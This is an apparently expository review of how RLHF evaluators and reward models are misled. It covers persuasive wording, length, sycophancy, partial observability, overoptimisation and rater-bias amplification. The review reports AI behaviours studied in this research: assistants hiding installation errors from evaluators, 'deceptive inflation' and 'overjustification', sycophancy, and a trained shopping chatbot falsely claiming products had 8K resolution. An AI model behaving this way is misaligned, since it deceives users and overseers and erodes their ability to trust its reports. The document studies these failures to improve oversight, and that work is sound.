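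It is hard to call that a mistake in reasoning, since people took the words to mean what they normally mean. But the researchers had set the tone without regard to whether the answer was likely to be right. They also measured the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. When they looked only at cases where the wording matched this measure, people's estimates followed the truth more closely, not because the readers were different but because the wording now carried information.

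Other kinds of persuasive wording may have similar effects, though the best recent figures are hard to interpret. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people 12 tasks each, with some responses worded neutrally and others persuasively. Scores on a "behavioral vulnerability index" averaged 0.58 for responses that invoked expert authority, 0.53 for emotional urgency, 0.49 for claims that most people agreed and 0.46 for appeals to altruism, compared with 0.22 for neutral responses.

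The researchers built this index themselves from compliance, trust and emotional reaction, so a higher score doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false. The effect size they report is about twice what their test statistic implies. The study supports the modest claim that framing changes how people respond, and perhaps that framing with authority has the largest effect.

### Length of explanation

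A long explanation normally takes time and effort to write, and an author who doesn't know the subject soon runs out of things to say. A long explanation also gives the reader more to check. A model can produce another hundred words in almost no time, whether or not they add anything.

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations as well as their tone in an experiment with 179 of their participants. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some with a short one, and some with only a statement of confidence. People thought an answer was more likely to be correct when its explanation was longer.

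Long explanations didn't make people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect answer at random and measured how often a person had given the correct one the higher estimate, where 0.5 is chance. The figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to mean anything. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so the explanations conveyed very little of the considerable information the models' probabilities contained about which answers were right.

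Most participants knew little about the exam subjects, and those who judged trivia answers were told not to look anything up. Readers who can check the extra claims might find them more useful. But raters who can't check them also seem to like length. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

### Agreement with one's own view

Agreement from an independent adviser is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a user is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and an adviser, working separately, is right about 80%. They will both be right 56% of the time and both wrong 6% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. If the adviser repeats the user's opinion instead, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time. A user who can't tell these advisers apart will be much too confident when the second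 kind agrees with them.

This second kind of adviser shows *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view when it is false or unsound. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophancy affects beginners. They gave 24 undergraduates two machine-learning programs to repair, each with four planted errors. Each student wrote down what they thought was wrong, then used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other.

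Students achieved on average 49% of the improvement possible from fixing all the errors with the corrective chatbot, and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not reliably different from zero. They asked mistaken questions at similar rates with both chatbots and relied on both at similar rates, but spent far more time following bad advice from the sycophantic one. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

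When asked to compare the chatbots, 17 of the 24 students didn't mention anything related to sycophancy. Of those 17, 12 noticed no difference and rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. Some who did notice a difference attributed it to how they had asked their questions. One student judged the corrective chatbot unreliable because it had contradicted a false belief the student held.

The size of the gap needs careful interpretation because both chatbots received notes on the student's misconceptions from another model that had seen the solutions, which made the corrective chatbot better informed than an ordinary assistant would be. The effect on students' beliefs was also narrower than the effect on their programs. The corrective chatbot made students more confident in correct beliefs relative to wrong ones, but the number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the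 two chatbots.

### Expertise, time and money

Paying people for accuracy made no difference in the one experiment here that tested it. Jakesch and colleagues offered half of the participants who judged dating profiles a $3 bonus for getting at least nine out of 12 right. Accuracy was 51.6% with the bonus and 51.4% without. Telling people after each answer whether they were right didn't help either, although this result doesn't cover proper training programmes.

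None of these studies directly varied the time people had. The typical participant in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues spent 14 seconds on a profile, but the study by Russell and colleagues suggests that haste doesn't explain the poor results. Its inexperienced judges wrote a paragraph explaining each verdict, and their pay rate implies they spent four to eight minutes per article, yet they did little better than chance. More time doesn't help much if the reader spends it on the wrong cues. It might help more with judging whether a text is true, because readers can look things up.

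Long sessions may make people's judgments less accurate. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy at judging news items rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, when people increasingly called items fake. Half of the participants judged 12 items or fewer, so this finding rests on the minority who continued. Raters may judge far more than 30 outputs in a day. If the finding holds for them, fatigue could make them more suspicious without improving their judgment.

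Experience has the best record, but it has to be relevant to the text being judged. The frequent AI users were excellent at recognising AI writing, but one who relied heavily on overused words did worse with Claude, where the overused words were unfamiliar. Another, who treated informality as a sign of a human author, caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of those that the researchers had asked the model to make more human.

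Being good at recognising AI authorship also doesn't show that someone can tell whether the content is true. A reader can know that a model overuses "crucial" and still not know whether CUDA is installed. The closest evidence on truth is mixed. In the sycophancy study, heavy chatbot use reduced the harm to students' beliefs, but neither heavy use nor familiarity with the subject predicted who noticed the sycophancy. The South Africans' knowledge of their country came with more trust, which made them worse at spotting fakes.

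### When a reasonable cue can be exploited

A cue can be reasonable to use and still be exploitable, because its reliability depends on the mix of texts a reader sees, and a generator can change that mix. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It sounds confident in 60 of the right answers and five of the wrong ones, so its confident answers are right 92% of the time. Then the developer makes the model sound confident in every answer, without changing how many it gets right. Its confident answers are now right only 80% of the time, but a reader who relies on the old pattern still expects 92%.

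The reader acted reasonably, and dropping the rule from the start would have made their judgments worse. Of the 35 hesitant answers, 15 were wrong, so tone was the best warning available. The reader can discover the change only by checking some answers against the facts. Reading more carefully won't help, because each answer looks just like the reliable ones from before.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose profiles to exploit people's habits, but raters who prefer confident answers could cause a similar selection through the reward model without anyone planning it.

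Generators can most easily exploit cues that are very easy to fake, such as contractions, length and an assured tone. A second opinion is harder to fake if the adviser hasn't heard the user's view first. The output of a small CUDA program is even harder to fake if someone other than the assistant runs it, because the easiest way to get the right output is to install CUDA.

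## What follows when the evaluator sees only part of the work

Careful evaluators who avoid these shortcuts can still approve bad work if nobody shows them the decisive fact. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. OpenAI and DeepMind were using RLHF to train simulated robots, with a person comparing pairs of short video clips of their behaviour. One robot that was supposed to grasp a ball instead put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

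The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the same evaluators to judge without further training.

Poor judgement may still have played a part, since a viewer who suspected the trick might have found a hint of it in the clip. The CUDA log is a purer case of missing information, because it looks the same whether the assistant skipped CUDA or hid a failure. *Partial observability* means that the evaluator sees only part of what the model did.

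### Judging a log by what may have caused it

Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF does under partial observability. Their model has these parts:

- s is the full sequence of states, meaning everything that happened during the attempt.
- G(s) is the true return, the total reward that the attempt deserves by the evaluator's own values.
- o is the observation, the part that the evaluator sees, such as a log.
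- B(s | o) is the evaluator's belief: how probable they think it is, having seen o, that s happened.
- G_obs(s) is the return as it looks to the evaluator.

The evaluator averages the true returns of everything that might have happened, weighted by belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here o is what the evaluator sees when s happens, and the sum runs over every possible sequence s′.

In the CUDA example, Lang and colleagues make the driver worth 1 and CUDA worth another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5 from the return, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r, which is 1 in the main experiments. The table shows the returns for an evaluator who thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely when there is no message about CUDA.

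| What happened after the driver was in place | CUDA message in the log | G | G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant stopped | None | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | None | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | Confirmation | 11 | 11 |

The evaluator estimates the silent log's return as −2, halfway between 1 and −5. The evaluator then chooses between logs by the Bradley–Terry rule, using G_obs in place of the true return. The silent log's G_obs is 2 higher than that of the log with the error, so the evaluator prefers the silent log about 88% of the time.

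This evaluator considers both explanations and averages them correctly, which is more than most people would do. Lang and colleagues therefore call their assumptions about the evaluator optimistic, and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

Ordinary RLHF misinterprets the choices because it assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It can therefore fit the 88% only by giving a hidden failure 2 points more than a visible one. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF recovers G_obs exactly, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. G_obs becomes the proxy reward, and training searches for the *policy*, or way of acting, with the highest average G_obs. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model.

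Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. A policy of showing errors gets 11 or −4, an average of 3.5, and the evaluator judges it accurately. A policy of hiding errors gets 11 or −5, an average of 3, but appears to the evaluator to get 11 or −2, an average of 4.5. Training therefore selects the policy that hides errors.

### Two ways to look better than the best policy

Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistakes by direction. An attempt's overestimation error is G_obs − G and its underestimation error is G − G_obs, with negative values of either set to zero. In the table, the evaluator overestimates the hidden failure by 3 and underestimates the attempt that stopped after the driver by 3. Each error for a policy is the average over the attempts it produces.

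They then define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also a higher average G_obs.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower average G.

Deceptive inflation is a functional notion of deception because it doesn't require intent. Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the evaluator better informed about good work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but instead spends the whole hour explaining. The adviser learns more about what the student did, but they never discuss what to do next.

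Their Theorem 4.5 applies when observations are deterministic, meaning that each state always produces the same one. RLHF selects a policy that is best by G_obs. If that policy isn't also best by the true return, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by the true return but not by G_obs.

The proof is short. For any policy,

average G_obs − average G = average overestimation − average underestimation

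The policy that RLHF selects has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger for the RLHF policy. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a higher G_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower G is overjustification. In the CUDA example, the left side is 0 for showing errors and 1.5 for hiding them, and all of the 1.5 comes from overestimation.

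The theorem doesn't predict how often RLHF will select a bad policy. If the best policy also looks best to the evaluator, RLHF will still select it, even if the evaluator misjudges many individual attempts.

### Trust rewards hiding, and suspicion rewards display

Hiding an error looks better to the evaluator than showing it whenever the evaluator's probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6 (about 83%). An evaluator who is 80% sure that the assistant hid a failure therefore still prefers the silent log, whose expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 1 = −3.8, to the visible error, whose value is −4. The 20% chance that the assistant never tried makes the difference, because the evaluator rates not trying so much higher than failing. If the evaluator doesn't mind concealment itself (r = 0), hiding keeps its advantage unless the evaluator is certain that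 the assistant hid a failure.

Above the threshold, RLHF trains the assistant to show errors, which is the right policy when CUDA installs half the time. But the same suspicion does harm when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is below one in three, the assistant should install only the driver. Suppose the chance is 10% and the evaluator, on seeing a silent log, is 90% sure of a hidden failure. Installing only the driver is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore leads to overjustification, in which the assistant makes an attempt that will usually fail because it shows the evaluator that nothing is hidden.

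A more trusting evaluator doesn't solve this, because below the threshold RLHF again trains the assistant to hide errors. No level of suspicion makes the assistant learn to stop, as long as CUDA has any chance of installing. If it tries CUDA with errors suppressed, it produces either a visible success or exactly the log it would have produced by stopping, so trying always looks better on average than stopping.

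In the other installation example, silence has the opposite meaning. The assistant has to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical computing. By default the NumPy command prints only errors, so silence after the Python installation means either that NumPy installed or that the assistant didn't try. A "verbose" option prints a long confirmation that the evaluator would rather not read. Not counting the value of Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r and a failure −1. The table gives each policy's average return when r = 1 and the NumPy installation works half the time. When the NumPy step is silent, the trusting evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy installed, and the suspicious one thinks there is a 10% chance.

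| Policy | True return | As it looks to the trusting evaluator | As it looks to the suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting evaluator trains the assistant to skip installing NumPy, because the evaluator takes silence as a sign of success. The suspicious evaluator trains it to install NumPy but print a confirmation that nobody wants. The trained behavior switches at a trust level of 30%, and neither evaluator gets the quiet installation, which is the best of the three outcomes.

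Lang and colleagues classify skipping NumPy as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, even though the policy displays nothing. It counts as overjustification because the trusting evaluator slightly underestimates quiet installations, and an assistant that does no work avoids that underestimation. The formal definition of overjustification therefore covers more than needless display.

The researchers also ran RLHF on both tasks over a range of penalties and beliefs. In the CUDA task, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy task, it differed from the prediction in four settings. These runs used a synthetic evaluator whose choice probabilities the researchers had computed, so the results confirm the algebra but aren't evidence about human raters.

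An ideal evaluator who knew exactly how the current policy behaved would not have this problem. If the assistant always tried CUDA and always hid its failures, such an evaluator would know that silence meant failure, and hiding failures would no longer improve the assistant's ratings. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, a perfect reasoner with this knowledge judges every policy correctly on average, but they call the case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so a belief about it that was once accurate may become wrong.

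### Crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed

If developers know what the evaluator believes, they may be able to reinterpret the feedback instead of changing the evaluator. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain the idea with the robot hand. Suppose the evaluator approves of a clip in which the hand is only in front of the ball, and the developers know that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped it. They can then treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, and reward actual grasping.

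In the NumPy example, the trusting evaluator's choices imply that a silent log is worth 4.5 more than Python alone. A learning algorithm that is given the evaluator's 90% belief can solve 0.9 × x + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 and find that a quiet success is worth 5. It can infer the zero for skipping NumPy from other logs, which have only one possible explanation.

Lang and colleagues tested this repair in four settings. They gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs and compared it with ordinary RLHF.

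| Task and chance of success | Belief on seeing silence | Ordinary RLHF learned to | Belief-aware RLHF learned to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try CUDA openly | Stop after driver | Stop after driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop after Python | Install quietly | Install quietly |
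| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

The repair worked in three of the four settings. Theorem 5.2 explains the failure. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator, the choices determine the true return only up to a constant and what Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*, written

ker B ∩ im Γ

The matrix B converts the returns of all possible sequences into the average return that the evaluator would assign to each observation. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves those averages unchanged. The set im Γ contains the returns that result from giving each state a fixed reward and adding up the rewards along each sequence. Adding a nonzero change that belongs to both sets to the true returns gives different possible returns that would have produced exactly the same feedback.

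In the CUDA task, a successful installation prints the same confirmation whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely. They will make the same choices if both kinds of success are worth 10, or if success with errors suppressed is worth 110 and ordinary success is worth −90, because the average is 10 either way. More comparisons can't rule out the absurd values, and an assistant trained on those values will suppress errors. The NumPy task has no ambiguity, but the CUDA setting with a 10% chance of success does, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck.

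Reinterpreting feedback can backfire. In another example, some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

When there is no ambiguity, Theorem 5.4 guarantees that a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The size of the resulting error depends on the case. If developers think the trusting NumPy evaluator's belief is 85% when it is really 90%, they will value a quiet success at about 5.3 instead of 5. The suspicious evaluator values a silent log at 0.5, and if developers think that evaluator's belief is 5% when it is really 10%, they will value a quiet success at 10, twice its real value.

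### Features instead of whole histories

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about *features*, high-level properties that the evaluator cares about, because nobody who reads a log of thousands of lines assigns a probability to every sequence that could have produced it. Each attempt has a true strength for each feature, and the evaluator has a belief about each strength. The true return is the sum of the true strengths, each multiplied by the value the evaluator places on that feature. The feedback is the same sum computed with the believed strengths.

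The problem includes poor judgement as well as missing information. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person reviews four blocks of code in full, and the relevant features are vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability that the reviewer doesn't notice. The reviewer believes none of the blocks is vulnerable, so their feedback would be the same whether they hated vulnerabilities or loved them. An algorithm could fit this feedback perfectly and still assign a positive value to vulnerabilities.

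Lang and Forré then add a fifth block, in which the reviewer does notice a vulnerability. Suppose the reviewer scores it −7 and gives 3 to a block they believe is just as valid but has no vulnerability. The algorithm can infer that a vulnerability is worth −10. If the algorithm can detect the vulnerability that the reviewer missed, it can apply the same −10 to that block. The reviewer is still wrong about that block, but the error no longer distorts the training.

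Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true return. Their Theorem 2.11 shows that it is enough for the features of every possible attempt to be weighted sums of the evaluator's beliefs about the observations they were shown. To meet this condition, the evaluator must sometimes recognise each kind of flaw that can occur, but needn't recognise it every time. If a flaw never shows up in anything the evaluator sees, the condition fails, however skilled they are.

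Even with completeness, developers still have to find out what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré argue that they may not need the exact belief model if they have one that *covers* it, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the exact model allows. By their Theorem 3.2, if the covering model is also complete, any values in it that fit the feedback give the correct return. However, a covering model can't be less ambiguous than the exact one, and a very flexible model may leave too much ambiguity.

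They illustrate this with a hand that presses a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower. A model that treats every position separately covers the evaluator's beliefs. It is also complete if it requires positions that are rotations or mirror images of each other to have the same value. Without that requirement, the feedback doesn't determine the return.

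For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest getting the features from the internal activations of a large AI model. Developers would give the model only what the evaluator saw and fit a linear function from its activations to the feedback. They would then give the model the full record and use the same function to score the attempt.

If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, the method is ordinary RLHF except that, during reward learning, the reward model is given only what the evaluator saw. This could matter a lot. An ordinary reward model is given the full record, including hidden errors in work the evaluator approved, so it learns to treat hidden errors as acceptable. A reward model restricted to what the evaluator saw is trained only on errors that the evaluator noticed and disliked, and it might penalize hidden errors too once it is given the full record.

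If the evaluator also misunderstands what they see, the large model has to imitate those misunderstandings. Lang and Forré propose prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They describe this as the most speculative part of the proposal and tested none of it. The method depends on the model's internal activations, which may not reflect what a person believes even when the model imitates that person's answers.

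### From toy installations to real evaluators

The theorems assume a single evaluator with fixed values, and the experiments use environments with only a few states. The researchers specified the evaluator's beliefs by hand, which nobody can do for a real workforce. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that hand-specified belief models don't transfer to the open-ended tasks AI agents now do.

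People's beliefs also shift with what they have been told. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which priming people to think differently about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. Lang and colleagues instead model beliefs about what the agent has done. But if raters' expectations change their preferences this easily, a single belief model for all raters will be wrong for many of them.

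Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on what the AI does. This excludes cases where an AI reports on its own work, such as when a system that manages someone's investments tells them their money is growing. Chatbots and coding assistants routinely make such reports, so the evaluator's evidence often comes partly from the generator.

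In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a setting of this kind, in which a shopping chatbot could read a full table of product features but customers had to ask it for information. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from a larger model playing the customer. The true value of a purchase was −1 if it didn't meet the customer's requirement, and a positive amount up to 1, depending on the price, if it did. When the simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

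Liang and colleagues then showed the simulated customer a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. With this change, the value of the purchases rose during training and ended above zero. In an online study with human participants, people who used the chatbot trained this way made better choices and were more satisfied. The results fit the prediction that RLHF rewards whatever looks good on the available evidence. However, the judge in training was a language model, and it may have accepted the chatbot's claims more readily than a human customer would.

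## How training turns raters' biases into model behaviour

The evaluators in the installation examples saw incomplete logs but weighed them perfectly. Real raters also rely on shortcuts, such as favouring answers that agree with them, and training can turn a slight bias of this kind into a strong habit. The bias appears first in the raters' choices, then in the reward model that developers fit to those choices, and finally in the model they train with it.

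### Early evidence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for raters' biases in 15,000 pairs of outputs that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which output was more truthful, then predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an output's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful outputs.

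The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the sycophantic answers, because each was the most persuasive of 4,096 drafts and the corrections gave no reasons. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Training with this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, and the model being trained was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

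Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when developers push hard on an imperfect reward model. Human comparisons are expensive, so a large reward model played the human. Its score counted as the true reward, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As optimisation against a smaller model continued, the proxy reward kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. This is called overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the true reward:

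best of N drafts: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. With best-of-N, the true reward peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain falls to zero. Training reward models on more comparisons gave better results, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

The simulated human's choices define the truth in this experiment, so they can't be wrong, and the decline comes entirely from modelling error. Shapira and colleagues instead assume unlimited comparisons to isolate what training does with a bias that the raters really have.

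### When training strengthens a habit

Suppose a user states a false belief. Let g be 1 if the output agrees with it and 0 if the output corrects it. The base model here is whatever model enters preference training, which has usually had some fine-tuning already. The ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the base model's probability for each output by e^(βr), where r is the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 follows:

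change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base model's outputs, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the same outputs. Training therefore increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour covaries positively with e^(βr) across these outputs.

For example, a base model might agree with the false belief 40% of the time. Agreement earns a reward 0.5 higher than correction, which means raters choose it about 62% of the time under the Bradley–Terry rule. At β = 2, each agreeing output gets e^(0.5 × 2) = 2.72 times the weight of a correcting one. The new rate of agreement is 0.4 × 2.72 / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6), or about 64%.

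| Optimisation pressure β | Relative weight on agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 64% |
| 5 | 12.2 | 89% |
| 10 | 148 | 99% |

The raters' preference for agreement is the same in every row. It becomes a strong habit in the model because training rewards the model for producing answers raters prefer, rather than for imitating their choices. If raters prefer agreement 62% of the time, the model does best by agreeing every time. Even a 56% preference, about as large as any that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature, would raise agreement from 40% to 69% at β = 5.

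When optimisation is weak, a simpler condition decides the direction. If p is the base model's rate of agreement, then

change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

Agreement rises if agreeing outputs score higher on average. At β = 0.1, the increase is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.2 percentage points.

Under strong optimisation, a developer who checks only mean rewards can misjudge which behaviour training will favour, because exponentiating the reward gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreement has the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, so at β = 0.1 its share of answers rises from 40% to about 41%. At β = 1 the high-scoring corrections dominate, and agreement drops to about 10%. Conversely, if a few agreeing answers score exceptionally well,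 strong training can favour agreement even though corrections score better on average.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N selection amplifies habits in much the same way:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is an output's reward quantile, the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than it does. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny lead in reward counts as much as a large one.

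In the example above, exactly one of two drafts will agree with the user 48% of the time, and both will agree 16% of the time. If a human rater picked between them, the final answer would agree with the user about 46% of the time (16% + 0.62 × 48%). The reward model scores the agreeing draft higher in every mixed pair, which raises the rate to 64%, or 87% with four drafts. Part of the amplification comes from replacing a rater who picks the agreeing draft in 62% of mixed pairs with a score that always favours it.

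### What counts as a biased rater

Only some comparisons can teach a reward model to favour agreement. If both outputs agree with the user, or both correct them, the rater's choice says nothing about agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues therefore define labeller bias over mixed pairs, with one output of each kind. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing output, then

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

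A positive B means a bias towards agreement. If the Bradley–Terry rule describes the raters exactly, B equals the gap in mean reward. A steady 62% gives a B of about 0.5, as in the example.

Raters can prefer agreement most of the time without training making a model more sycophantic. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 62% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only once in 200 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement about 56% of the time overall, but the rare, lopsided defeats make B slightly negative (−0.09), so weak optimisation would make this model less sycophantic.

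Real choices won't fit the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. Theorem 5 still guarantees a positive reward gap if B is large enough relative to the misfit. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, B has to exceed about 0.22, and in the example it is well above that. With an average error of 5 percentage points, the threshold rises to 0.56 and the guarantee no longer covers the example. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case with four possible answers in which B is positive but the learned reward favours corrections.

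Raters' bias towards agreement favours whichever side the user takes, so balancing the political views in a dataset doesn't remove it. Raters could prefer an answer that agrees with a climate sceptic and also one that agrees with a climate activist.

Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong. They may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when chatbot users click a thumbs-up button. They didn't test this, but a developer could do so by having other people rate the same conversations.

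Collecting more opinions on each pair can help or hurt. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences, which works if most raters recognise the better answer. But if five raters each have a 62% chance of choosing the agreeing answer, the majority will choose it about 72% of the time, and a reward model trained on the majority votes would learn a reward gap nearly twice as large. Checking whether raters agree with each other doesn't solve the problem, because *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias.

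### Testing the direction of drift

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding either a user's guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored the answers with three public reward models, and the agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

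Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, and the theory predicts that optimisation should reduce sycophancy on those prompts. The researchers checked this by drawing drafts from a different model and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of drafts grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean reward and fell on the others. After reinforcement learning, that model was also more sycophantic across all the prompts than before.

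This is good evidence that rewards shape behaviour, but weaker evidence about why the rewards favoured agreement. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers and didn't control for length or tone, so the agreeing answers may also have sounded warmer or more assured. In one of their example prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue, which isn't clearly a false belief. The reward models were small, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The experiment also didn't measure the raters whose comparisons had trained those reward models, so it can't show that they had the bias.

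### Errors the raters never made

A reward model can also acquire biases that its raters lack. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting ("structure"), jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and gave the same pairs to four reward models.

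The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, while random choices would disagree in about half. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

| Feature | What Bharadwaj and colleagues found for reward models |
|---|---|
| Length | Chose the padded answer 60.1% of the time |
| Structure | Chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly did too |
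| Jargon | Disagreed with people in more than half of pairs |
| Vagueness | Disagreed with people in more than half of pairs |
| Sycophancy | Chose it no more often than people did, but disagreed with them in about 41% of pairs |

The result for jargon suggests how such errors arise. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the output with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two outputs used it. Yet people liked jargon less when the researchers added it to an answer without changing anything else. Jargon in the original data may have tended to come with better content, so the raters could have been choosing the content while the reward model learned to give jargon higher scores.

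Reward models had no stronger overall preference for sycophantic answers than people did, so the two disagreed about which sycophantic answers were better. This suggests that reward models don't always exaggerate people's preference for flattery. The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

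Extra training on examples that penalised these features reduced the reward models' overall disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. On sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already chose sycophantic responses less often than people did and the training widened that gap.

Newer reward models have similar faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer dropped by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged version of the same answer. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study similarly overlooked errors in assertive text, so this bias could have started with raters.

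The length results are harder to attribute to raters. An older reward model favoured long answers, as expected if it had learned people's preference for length. Several newer ones penalised long answers, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how optimisation pressure can shift to another flawed cue after such a correction. It also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length bias in people's choices.

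The evaluator in RLHF can be at fault in two places, the raters and the reward model. Giving both the same pairs of outputs is a direct way to find out which is at fault. If both score the worse output higher, better training or better evidence for the raters might help. If only the reward model does, improving the raters would not address the problem.

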